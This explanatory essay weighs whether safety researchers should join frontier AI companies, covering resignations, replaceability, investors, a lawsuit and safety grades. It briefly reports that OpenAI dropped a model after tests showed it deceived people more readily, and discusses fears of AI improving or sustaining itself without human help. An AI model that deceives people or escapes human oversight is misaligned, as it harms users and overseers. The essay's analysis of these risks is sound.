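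One reader, Greg Colbourn, thought the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. But Carlsmith can consistently hold that a wiser world would forbid this work and that he should help make it safer in this one. His prediction about Anthropic is easier to doubt. He was wary of any argument that relied on the company doing the right thing even if it badly hurt its business. About three months after he started, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back unsafe models regardless of what its rivals did. It has since let evaluators embed in the company and delayed a training run, so the first year of evidence is mixed.

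### Coxon's and Bengio's reasons for leaving

According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Jacob Coxon did pretraining research for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. When he announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but he criticised them for different things.

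He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that more of OpenAI's staff were there just for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes. Frequent leaks also made people there reluctant to talk openly. People at Anthropic debated the dangers freely, but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

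In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he has not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he expects that the pressure to race will make people cut corners later, and thinks "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps them justify going ahead. He wants the leading companies to agree at least not to accelerate recursive self-improvement, and thinks preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities.

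Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10 percent, wrote that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also quotes the safety researcher Joe Benton, who called the account "broadly accurate". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that even Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

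A month later Yoshua Bengio addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and asked those who put safety first to leave. Bengio admits that there are "real reasons to continue", above all the information and resources insiders have, and says he isn't judging people who stay. He asks them to think honestly about whether their employers are bringing humanity closer to disaster, and whether they want to help with that. He doubts that regulation will arrive in time. He also offers them work, saying that LawZero and similar nonprofits lack time "and people like you".

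Coxon and Bengio both regret work that made AI more capable. Coxon answered "Definitely" when asked about his regret, but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. Carlsmith defended a job shaping how a model behaves. An alignment researcher could therefore accept everything Coxon says about pretraining and still take a job like Carlsmith's, provided that alignment work doesn't have much the same effect on capabilities.

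### Whether the work speeds up AI

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, sums up a dispute on LessWrong about prosaic alignment, which means practical work on making today's kinds of model behave. Critics argue that the methods won't carry over to superintelligence. They say the work mainly brings the next release closer, since a company can't release a model until it behaves well enough. They add that it may also prevent a frightening but survivable accident that would have persuaded governments to pause AI development. Defenders reply that researchers are learning things that may carry over. At the least, they expect the work to make the next generation or two of models safe to use, and they think those models could help with the harder problems.

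Coxon gives the critics some support, since he thinks the Hugging Face attack made an agreement among American companies more likely. But OpenAI employed alignment researchers throughout, and their work didn't prevent the attack, so there may still be plenty of such warnings even when an alignment team does its best.

The concern that safety research also advances capabilities is harder to dismiss. In its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives the example of training models on human feedback, which made them easier to control but arguably sped up the whole field. It guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces the risk on balance, but says people disagree strongly about which research does.

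Other jobs are easier to judge. The review says that protecting powerful models from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, recruitment and research on bigger models, unless one feels "awesome" about the company as a force for good, because these jobs mainly help the company build powerful AI sooner.

The review, last substantially updated in August 2024, says that work on a model after pretraining is less likely to speed up progress towards the most powerful AI. That claim now seems outdated, because by Mowshowitz's account nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from training after pretraining. Much alignment work is also done in post-training, so a researcher can no longer assume that a job in that area is harmless.

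### Whether a replacement would care less

Halberstadt thinks this dispute is useful for independent researchers choosing what to study, but "completely misguided" as a reason to refuse a company's offer. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Halberstadt argues that if a safety researcher turns down a job, someone equally good who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. That person will work on whatever gets the current model released, whereas the safety researcher could choose research that might still help with superintelligence.

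A simple calculation shows what this argument relies on. Let B be the safety benefit of your work and H the harm it does by speeding up AI, measured in the same invented units. A replacement would produce B′ and H′, and r is the chance that the company would find one. The difference you make by taking the job is:

(B − H) − r(B′ − H′)

Suppose B is 10 and H is 4. The replacement is just as skilled but less interested in superintelligence, so B′ is 6 and H′ is 4, and r is 0.9. You make a difference of (10 − 4) − 0.9 × (6 − 4), or 4.2. The table changes one assumption at a time.

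| Assumption | Difference you make |
|---|---|
| The original example | 4.2 |
| The company would certainly find a replacement (r = 1) | 4.0 |
| The company has an even chance of finding one (r = 0.5) | 5.0 |
| The work speeds up AI far more, whoever does it (H = H′ = 9) | 3.7 |
| The replacement does equally useful safety work (B′ = 10) | 0.6 |

In this example, the replacement's priorities affect the result far more than the company's chance of finding one. More than doubling the harm changes the result only slightly, because most of the harm would happen even if you didn't work there.

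Whether to take the job also depends on what you would achieve elsewhere. If you would otherwise write ordinary software, which does roughly nothing for AI safety, 4.2 is a good reason to take it, but if you could add 5 at METR, that would be the better choice. Halberstadt's claim is much narrower than his title suggests. He says in the comments that he is advising people who, like him, would otherwise be ordinary software engineers. He tells anyone who already has a more useful job in AI safety to keep it.

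A commenter called RationalElf countered that if equally good people really are waiting for the alignment jobs, anyone worried about extinction is free to work at places such as METR or the advocacy group Encode AI, which probably can't use people who don't share that worry. RationalElf thinks those teams reduce existential risk more per person than the alignment teams at most companies. RationalElf also doubts that equally good people are waiting, because companies sometimes leave alignment jobs empty or give them to much weaker candidates.

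The result is different for a job that makes models stronger and has no safety benefit. Suppose you would do 10 units of harm in that job, and a slightly less able replacement would do 9. If r is 0.9, taking the job does 1.9 units of net harm. If r is 0.5, it does 5.5. Here the answer depends heavily on how easily the company could replace you. If it could certainly find someone exactly as good, the net harm would be zero, and the same argument would excuse almost any job. Halberstadt admits in a footnote that he has no black-and-white answer to why his reasoning shouldn't also justify frontier research, which he considers obviously bad.

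80,000 Hours finds the replaceability argument, that someone else would do the job anyway, fairly weak. A company that offers you a job probably expects you to do it better than its next choice, so if the work is harmful, you would probably do more harm. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent, so an extra applicant increases the total amount of work done. The review adds that, under common-sense morality, people shouldn't do harmful work even when somebody else would do it. These points matter most for capabilities jobs, while being better than the next candidate is a reason to accept an alignment job.

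### Whether insiders change decisions

Halberstadt expects people inside a company to have far more influence than people outside it. The strongest evidence of staff power is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman regained control and replaced the board. This suggests that staff can overturn even the dismissal of a chief executive if enough of them act together, but OpenAI's employees used that power against the nonprofit board that was supposed to protect the company's mission.

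Safety staff have had smaller successes. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model deceived people more readily, which outsiders would have struggled to find out before the launch. But OpenAI's leaders had dismissed staff warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

The employees' letter on pacing, which Nolan says more than 1,300 people signed, helped make the idea respectable, but it has not obviously slowed any developer. On 28 August, about a month after the letter appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

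Putting people who worry about existential risk in senior positions doesn't always lead to stricter rules. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued inside Anthropic for the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that withdrew its main promise. He may have been right, but anyone who joins a company to strengthen its commitments will probably have some equally worried colleagues who want to loosen them.

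Many employees don't try to change decisions. Coxon told TIME that before leaving, he had talked to many colleagues who shared his concerns. He described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it safe. RationalElf thinks that most alignment staff don't speak up assertively, but that a few who speak up have a huge effect. 80,000 Hours advises people not to join mainly to influence a company's culture, and to treat such influence only as a possible bonus. It adds that managers listen more to criticism from people who are very good at their jobs.

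### What pay and colleagues do to judgement

Much of the pay at these companies is in shares, so a decision that slows the business also costs its employees money. In September, Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to list at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. New employees there must stay six months before any of their shares vest. Coxon left after four months and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Other researchers had resigned over safety only after years of work, presumably keeping their vested shares. Giving up four months' worth of unvested shares is easier than giving up several years' worth, so his example may not help longer-serving colleagues much.

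Carlsmith accepts that owning Anthropic shares could bias him. He told readers that he would accept them for now and might give them up later, and he plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. That plan makes it easier for him to resign, but he still has a conflict of interest while he stays. The conflict would be most serious in the decision he cares about most, whether Anthropic should drop out of the race.

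Companies have also used money to keep former staff quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened them with the loss of their shares if they refused. Carlsmith says Anthropic had similar secret agreements, which he calls bad, but has stopped enforcing them. Confidentiality rules still apply to research. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that opposes joining, warns that an employee who helps find an important alignment insight may not be allowed to take it outside the company.

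Attachment to one's work can cause bias, as money can. Bengio says that for years he fell into "motivated reasoning", telling himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would fix them in time. He was a university professor, so a frontier company's salary can't explain it. He loved the work and couldn't face the idea that it might do harm. People who leave for a nonprofit give up company shares, but they may grow just as attached to the nonprofit's approach. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company, so that you don't spend all your time with people whose incomes depend on its success. The same advice would suit people at a nonprofit or a campaign.

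### What a public resignation achieves

Resignations over safety have had very different effects.

| Who left | Views of the announcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in two days | Little visible political response |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | 169 million in five days | US senators and British politicians called for action |

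The 2024 departures from OpenAI led to a public outcry that forced the company to stop threatening former employees' shares to keep them from criticizing it. This made it easier for employees who left later to speak publicly. The departures did not stop OpenAI from disbanding its Superalignment team.

Sharma had led Anthropic's research on safeguards. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Sharma's letter on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The letter did not include a specific reason for leaving, which made it hard for anyone to act on.

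Coxon was more junior than Leike and left a company with a better reputation for safety. Within about two days of his post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development.

Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. By the time Coxon resigned, most Americans had turned against new data centres, and the summer's hacking incidents were still recent. He also warns that people can come to believe a claim, true or false, partly because they keep seeing it. The number of views is therefore no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma or Leike.

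The reaction also depended on people who had not resigned. Coxon drew the attention, but a reader could easily dismiss someone who had left after four months. The head of alignment science at the same company was harder to dismiss. Hubinger and Marks confirmed the central claim while keeping their jobs, so at Anthropic, at least, employees can give a blunt public warning.

The effect of all this inside the companies is hard to tell. Amodei's first essay on pacing and the White House Accord both came out in September, and Anthropic's training delay followed in November. But the companies had been under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter since July. Coxon probably helped create the conditions for these decisions, but nobody has shown that any of them would have gone differently without him.

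Halberstadt thinks a resignation would have more effect if several employees coordinated it. He advises people to state publicly, before they start a job, what would make them quit, so that friends can hold them to it. This would also help with the problem of pay, because people would set their limits before they had shares to lose. But in the most consequential group resignation so far, seven people left OpenAI in 2021, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic, which added another competitor to the race.

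### What 80,000 Hours now advises

80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It first published the review in June 2023 and began revising it in May 2024 because the events of the past year had made it more concerned about working for these companies (Koehler, 2024). It still thinks a job at one of them is the best option for some people, especially in safety research, security or the design of safety policies. It advises people who take these jobs to keep enough savings to quit, and to watch for the company moving them from a safety job into a harmful one.

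80,000 Hours has a conflict of interest. It recommends an article by Karnofsky on what AI companies can do, and discloses that he co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Its review still includes a long case against joining these companies, and lists METR, Redwood Research and the British and American government institutes among the alternatives.

The advice is also old for a fast-moving field. The review says powerful general AI could arrive "potentially in the next few decades". In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that AI research could be automated within a few years, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him. If so, one of the review's main arguments for joining is weaker. The review argues that for people early in their careers, the skills and contacts they gain at a frontier company can matter more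 than their immediate work, because they will have many years to use them. A researcher who joins in 2027 may have only two or three years, so the work has to be worth doing from the start.

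## Which companies researchers try to influence

Researchers who don't work for an AI company can still try to change what it does. Some have bought shares in a developer or taken a seat on its board. Others criticise it in public, recruit its staff, lobby for laws or take it to court. Most of this effort focuses on a few American companies, partly because they are the most advanced and partly because of friendships and investments that began more than ten years ago.

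### Early investors in DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg met one of their first big investors, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the institute now called MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who feared AI, invested in later rounds, and his fund eventually owned about 1 percent of the company.

Tallinn put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including DeepMind and later Anthropic. He explained his approach in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023): "I want to displace money that doesn't care". He assumed that these companies would find investors anyway, so a worried investor might as well replace an unworried one. This works if a company sells a fixed number of shares, but if it takes the extra money and hires more researchers, the worried investor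 has helped speed up the AI development he is worried about.

A 1 percent shareholder can ask questions and make introductions but can't outvote larger shareholders. DeepMind's early investors lost even that influence when Google bought the company in 2014. By 2023 Tallinn thought he had failed to steer AI towards safety, though an investor can't easily tell what a company would have done without him. He was still worried in 2026, when he told the podcaster Steve Hsu that AI might become able to sustain and improve itself without human help.

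### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy and would help oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) states that the funder expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The funder thought that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. That prediction was right, and it is still the main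 argument for engaging with frontier developers.

Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement from people worried about AI, which could be worth more to it than the money. Microsoft's investment two years later was more than 30 times as large, so the grant money probably did little to speed up OpenAI. The endorsement could have done more if it persuaded talented people to work there.

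Open Philanthropy promised to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". There seems to be no detailed public answer. In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one commenter says Karnofsky made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them, but that a single director's influence is hard to establish. The same commenter rejects the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant. The discussion also includes a recollection that Sam Altman offered the seat as a friendly invitation and would not have minded a refusal. If so, OpenAI didn't need the money, and the grant did less harm than its critics feared but also gave Open Philanthropy little power over the company.

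Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview, though he called OpenAI's overall effect on the world highly debatable. He had left the board in 2021, when his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board the same year. In 2023 she voted to dismiss Altman, but the staff soon got the decision reversed, which showed that a board seat gave much less influence than it had seemed to.

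### Anthropic's founders and first funders

The seven people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic chose to build their own company rather than keep trying to influence OpenAI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who say the founders thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also say that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman didn't get on.

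The company's early money came largely from people who shared the founders' fears. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, led a $580 million round the next year, months before his business collapsed in a fraud. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers.

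Investors like these should be more willing than most to let a company slow down, but a frontier developer soon needs more money than they have. Google and Amazon invested billions. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its stock-market listing and another $26 billion in a private sale. Together, these sums are more than 800 times the size of Tallinn's round.

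At all three companies, people worried about AI got involved early, when their money or advice was valuable, and lost influence as the company found richer backers. Anthropic is a partial exception, because its founders still run it. The founders and their former allies now disagree about whether the effort succeeded there.

### How each position picks its targets

| Position | Main target | Lever |
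|---|---|---|
| Stay at the frontier and lead by example | OpenAI, Google and other rivals for the same staff and customers | Example, followed by law |
| Keep building, but slow down together | The US government and the leading American developers | Staff and law |
| Stop first, then negotiate | The governments of the United States and China | Treaty and public criticism |
| Build outside commercial firms | Safety-minded staff at every frontier developer | Staff, by persuading them to leave |

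Anthropic can lead by example to influence companies that compete with it for employees. Its example has much less effect on a company whose leaders dismiss the danger, or on a Chinese developer that recruits from different universities. Anthropic therefore also needs laws that apply to the companies that won't follow its example.

Supporters of a joint slowdown rely heavily on employees. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviewed six years of campaigns by AI workers and credited their successes to a shared culture and to companies' intense competition for scarce talent. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fit this explanation, since they include senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta whom their employers would struggle to replace. But staff will lose some of this bargaining power as AI takes over more research, which is a reason to use it soon.

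The same people also want laws, and the politics have become easier for them. A political fund called Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, some of it from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 the fund was reporting no new donations for the latest quarter, while funds that favour safety rules had become a major force. Democrats who want to regulate AI then won control of Congress.

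MIRI aims at governments because it doesn't think any company can build superintelligence safely, even one persuaded by its critics. Other campaigners are trying to set up parts of an international oversight system first. The scientists' letter that Bengio and Hinton signed in October asked for a body that would set standards for containing AI models and record every failure. Alex Riehl noted in BetaKit's report on the letter that Canada's AI minister had recently suggested a "technology stability board" with some similar powers. Such a body would fall far short of a halt, but it would give governments some practice in supervising AI together.

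Bengio appeals to individuals, so he doesn't need to persuade a chief executive or win an election. But the people most likely to respond are those who worry most about extinction, and Anthropic probably employs an unusually large share of them. If many leave, the most careful developers could lose their most careful staff, while a company that never hired such people would lose nobody. This loss is worth accepting if LawZero's work succeeds, or if safety staff mainly help their employers to race, but not if the departures only make a frontier company more reckless.

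#### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits also turned to the courts, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco and asking a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups, so the suit is a sign that fears of extinction have spread beyond specialists.

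The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

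In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs use the companies' own warnings against them. Of those warnings in general, they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They cite Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. They also cite remarks by Altman, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

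Citing the companies' own leaders is clever, since the companies can hardly call them hysterical. But a warning about a future product is weaker evidence that a company is breaking the law today, and a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to halt. The suit could also lead executives to say less. Anthropic's frankness about extinction has been useful to everyone in this debate, and its lawyers now have a good reason to discourage it.

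### Why the most receptive company gets so much criticism

For most of Anthropic's history, people who worked on AI safety considered it one of their closest allies, but in 2026 many of them publicly broke with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He told Nolan, "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," and said many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

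Nobody has surveyed researchers to find out how common this view is. It could be right, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still be the most likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic has a 50 percent chance of building superintelligence first and a 20 percent chance of losing control of it if it does. The chance that Anthropic both builds it first and loses control is then 10 percent. For a careless rival with a 20 percent chance of being first and a 40 percent chance of losing control, it is 8 percent. Praising Anthropic's safety work therefore doesn't answer Adler, because the risk also depends on how far ahead the company is.

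The break was easiest to see on 19 November, when Daniela Amodei joked at the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York that some people called Anthropic weird, and stressed its "safety-first" culture. Her brother Dario said that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start. That day, protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion by the close of trading, but its value had fallen towards $1 trillion by the end of the month.

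An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had tried to show that careful developers can succeed commercially, and to make safety something that AI companies compete on. "We remain true to our vision," the spokesperson said. This fairly summarizes the race to the top, a theory the protesters already knew. They wanted to know why a company with these fears is using AI to build better AI, and the spokesperson's reply didn't address that question.

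Several things make Anthropic a natural target even for people who think OpenAI or SpaceX is worse:

- Its leaders respond. Amodei answered Nathan Calvin's complaints within two days, and the company agreed to revise its leaked bill after a weekend of criticism.
- It has promised more than its rivals, so critics can more often show that it has broken or weakened a promise.
- Its critics and its employees often know one another and read the same essays. An argument on LessWrong may reach the person who makes the decision.
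- It may be furthest along in using AI to do AI research, which is what many of these critics fear most.

Disappointment probably matters too. People feel more strongly about a friend who lets them down than about a stranger who never promised anything.

Pressing Anthropic because it listens makes sense as long as it leads to changes, but other companies may conclude that promises and frank warnings bring more trouble than they are worth. Critics could reduce this risk by saying clearly when a company has done better than its rivals and by applying the same tests to all of them. Campaigners can also influence companies other than Anthropic. OpenAI has changed in response to criticism, notably in 2024, when it stopped threatening to take away former employees' shares.

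#### What the listing changed

Many of Anthropic's former allies expect shareholders to make it less careful. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares control with the founders, is a partial defence against this. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who points out that the trustees don't make day-to-day decisions and has little hope that the Trust will be important after Anthropic goes public. A former employee doubted that the Trust had any meaningful power.

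Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, gives a slightly different account in the same article. She says the Trust and the founders together hold the real power, so outsiders must decide whether to trust them. If she is right, ordinary shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to race. But they can sell their shares, and a falling price would make it harder for the company to raise money and keep staff it pays partly in shares. So far there is little evidence that shareholders punish caution, since the shares rose when Anthropic announced its training delay.

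### Companies that get less attention

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. It covered six companies in 2024, eight in December 2025 and nine in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. For that edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, including testing for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. They graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.

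The table compares those grades with the list of defendants in the lawsuit. It is a rough measure of who gets scrutiny.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Did the nonprofits sue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
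| xAI, now part of SpaceX | F | 0.65 | Yes, through SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |
| Amazon | Not graded | – | No |
| Moonshot | Not graded | – | No |

Researchers argue most about the three companies with the best grades, though even those grades are poor. No company got more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risk. The reviewers want Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the three failing companies are from the United States, China and Europe.

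The grades partly measure openness. The institute can't inspect a company's security or check most of what the company reports, and it gives companies credit for answering its survey and endorsing its statement against superintelligence. A secretive company could therefore be safer than its grade suggests, but secrecy is itself a problem when outsiders have no other way to learn about the risk.

#### Meta and SpaceX

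Meta used to be the hardest large company to interest in the risk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute recorded in 2025 that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, called such fears "complete B.S." LeCun has since left, and in July 2026 the chief scientist of Meta's AI division signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Meta also published a fuller safety framework and rose from sixth to fourth in the index. It now seems easier to influence, so campaigners who still ignore it are probably making a mistake. One obvious demand would be that Meta stop enforcing an agreement that keeps a former employee from criticising the company. The reviewers say that enforcing it undermines Meta's protection for whistleblowers.

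Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and once compared building it to "summoning the demon". Yet the reviewers found no evidence that xAI, SpaceX's AI division, had a meaningful safety team or any procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about release. The company scored below two Chinese companies, and in 2026 it stopped answering the institute's survey.

SpaceX gets less detailed criticism than Anthropic partly because it has made few promises and has few well-known safety researchers who might argue back or resign. Whether it is still worth pressing depends on how much another month of campaigning would achieve at each company. Suppose another month spent on Anthropic has a 2 percent chance of changing its plans, and the change would do 10 units of good, for an expected benefit of 0.2. The same month spent on SpaceX has a 0.5 percent chance of achieving a change worth 20 units,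 for an expected benefit of 0.1. Anthropic is the better target, even though SpaceX is the more dangerous company in this example. But if so many people already criticise Anthropic that another month adds only a 0.5 percent chance, the expected benefit there falls to 0.05, and SpaceX becomes the better target.

In practice, campaigners can't measure these chances, but they can see that hundreds of people have read every line of Anthropic's policies and very few have done the same for SpaceX.

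#### Amazon and Mistral

Amazon is missing from both lists, although it makes its own models. Shultz (2026) reports in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest private investors, along with Google and Microsoft. Researchers have discussed Anthropic's founders and trustees at length, but have written far less about what its big investors want. An investor that also supplies computing power could make a pause easier or harder, so Amazon deserves more attention from researchers.

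Mistral, the leading European developer, had the lowest score. The reviewers say its leaders often downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Appeals to conscience are unlikely to work on leaders who don't believe in the danger, but the company is subject to European law, so regulators have a better way to influence it. Neglecting Mistral seems reasonable for someone who mainly fears recursive self-improvement, since it is not among the companies closest to automating AI research. Neglect is harder to excuse for someone worried about misuse, which doesn't require the most advanced model.

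#### Chinese developers

The institute grades three Chinese developers: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It says that none has published a full safety framework and that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. It gave reviewers a guide to Chinese law to make the comparison fairer. One reviewer, Yi Zeng, leads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

Moonshot is the most important omission, given how well its Kimi K3.1 Pro did in the British government's hacking tests. The institute chose its companies in April, using public model rankings and a rule that each leading continent should be represented. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't come out until October. Leaving Moonshot out of the next edition would be hard to justify.

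Western researchers have few ways to pressure Chinese AI companies. They can't easily protest outside Moonshot's offices or persuade its staff to resign in public. Reuters, cited by the Future of Life Institute, reported that the Chinese government had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. A moral appeal to DeepSeek would therefore have to overcome government control, so it makes more sense to approach the government directly, as MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose.

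Some Chinese developers, however, have expressed concern about AI. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025, though the heads of the leading American companies did not. Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a state-backed conference that AI could profoundly disrupt society, although he was talking about jobs rather than extinction. Researchers who assume that nobody in China will listen may be overlooking people who already agree with them.

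Liability law could influence some companies that ignore researchers' arguments. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its AI causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) warns that this might not work and could discourage developers from releasing models that anyone can download. People who worry about Chinese open models might welcome that effect, but a Chinese company with no property in America could ignore an American court, leaving its American competitors to bear the cost. Liability also offers no remedy for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

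Researchers who fear that AI will soon improve itself are, on the whole, right to spend most of their effort on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because those companies are likely to build such AI first. If the leading companies slow down, researchers should shift some of that effort to Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot. Those companies would get closer to catching up each month, and an agreement would fail unless somebody had already worked out how to include them.

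### Money, friendship and judgement

Many people in this debate have worked for, funded or married one another. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships. It also wrote that it relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI to be one of the two leading developers, but did not say which advisers.

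People still move easily between these organisations. Joe Carlsmith went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, and showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* to the communications staff of both before publishing it. Ajeya Cotra, whose research he praises in the essay, has since analysed OpenAI's loss figures for METR. A small field needs experienced people, and someone who has worked at several organisations may judge them better, but this movement can easily leave the funder, the company and the evaluator with the same blind spots.

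#### What scholars have found

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how this community formed. They trace it to three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) and describe four ways in which its members spread them:

1. Career advice and online forums bring people in and give them a common language.
2. Forecasts of AI progress make the danger seem concrete and urgent.
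3. Research papers turn the worry into technical problems.
4. Prize competitions reward people for working on those problems.

The description clearly fits 80,000 Hours, LessWrong and the AI Futures Project. An earlier account of the research by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, adds that members have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their views in the global debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. It recommends that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it.

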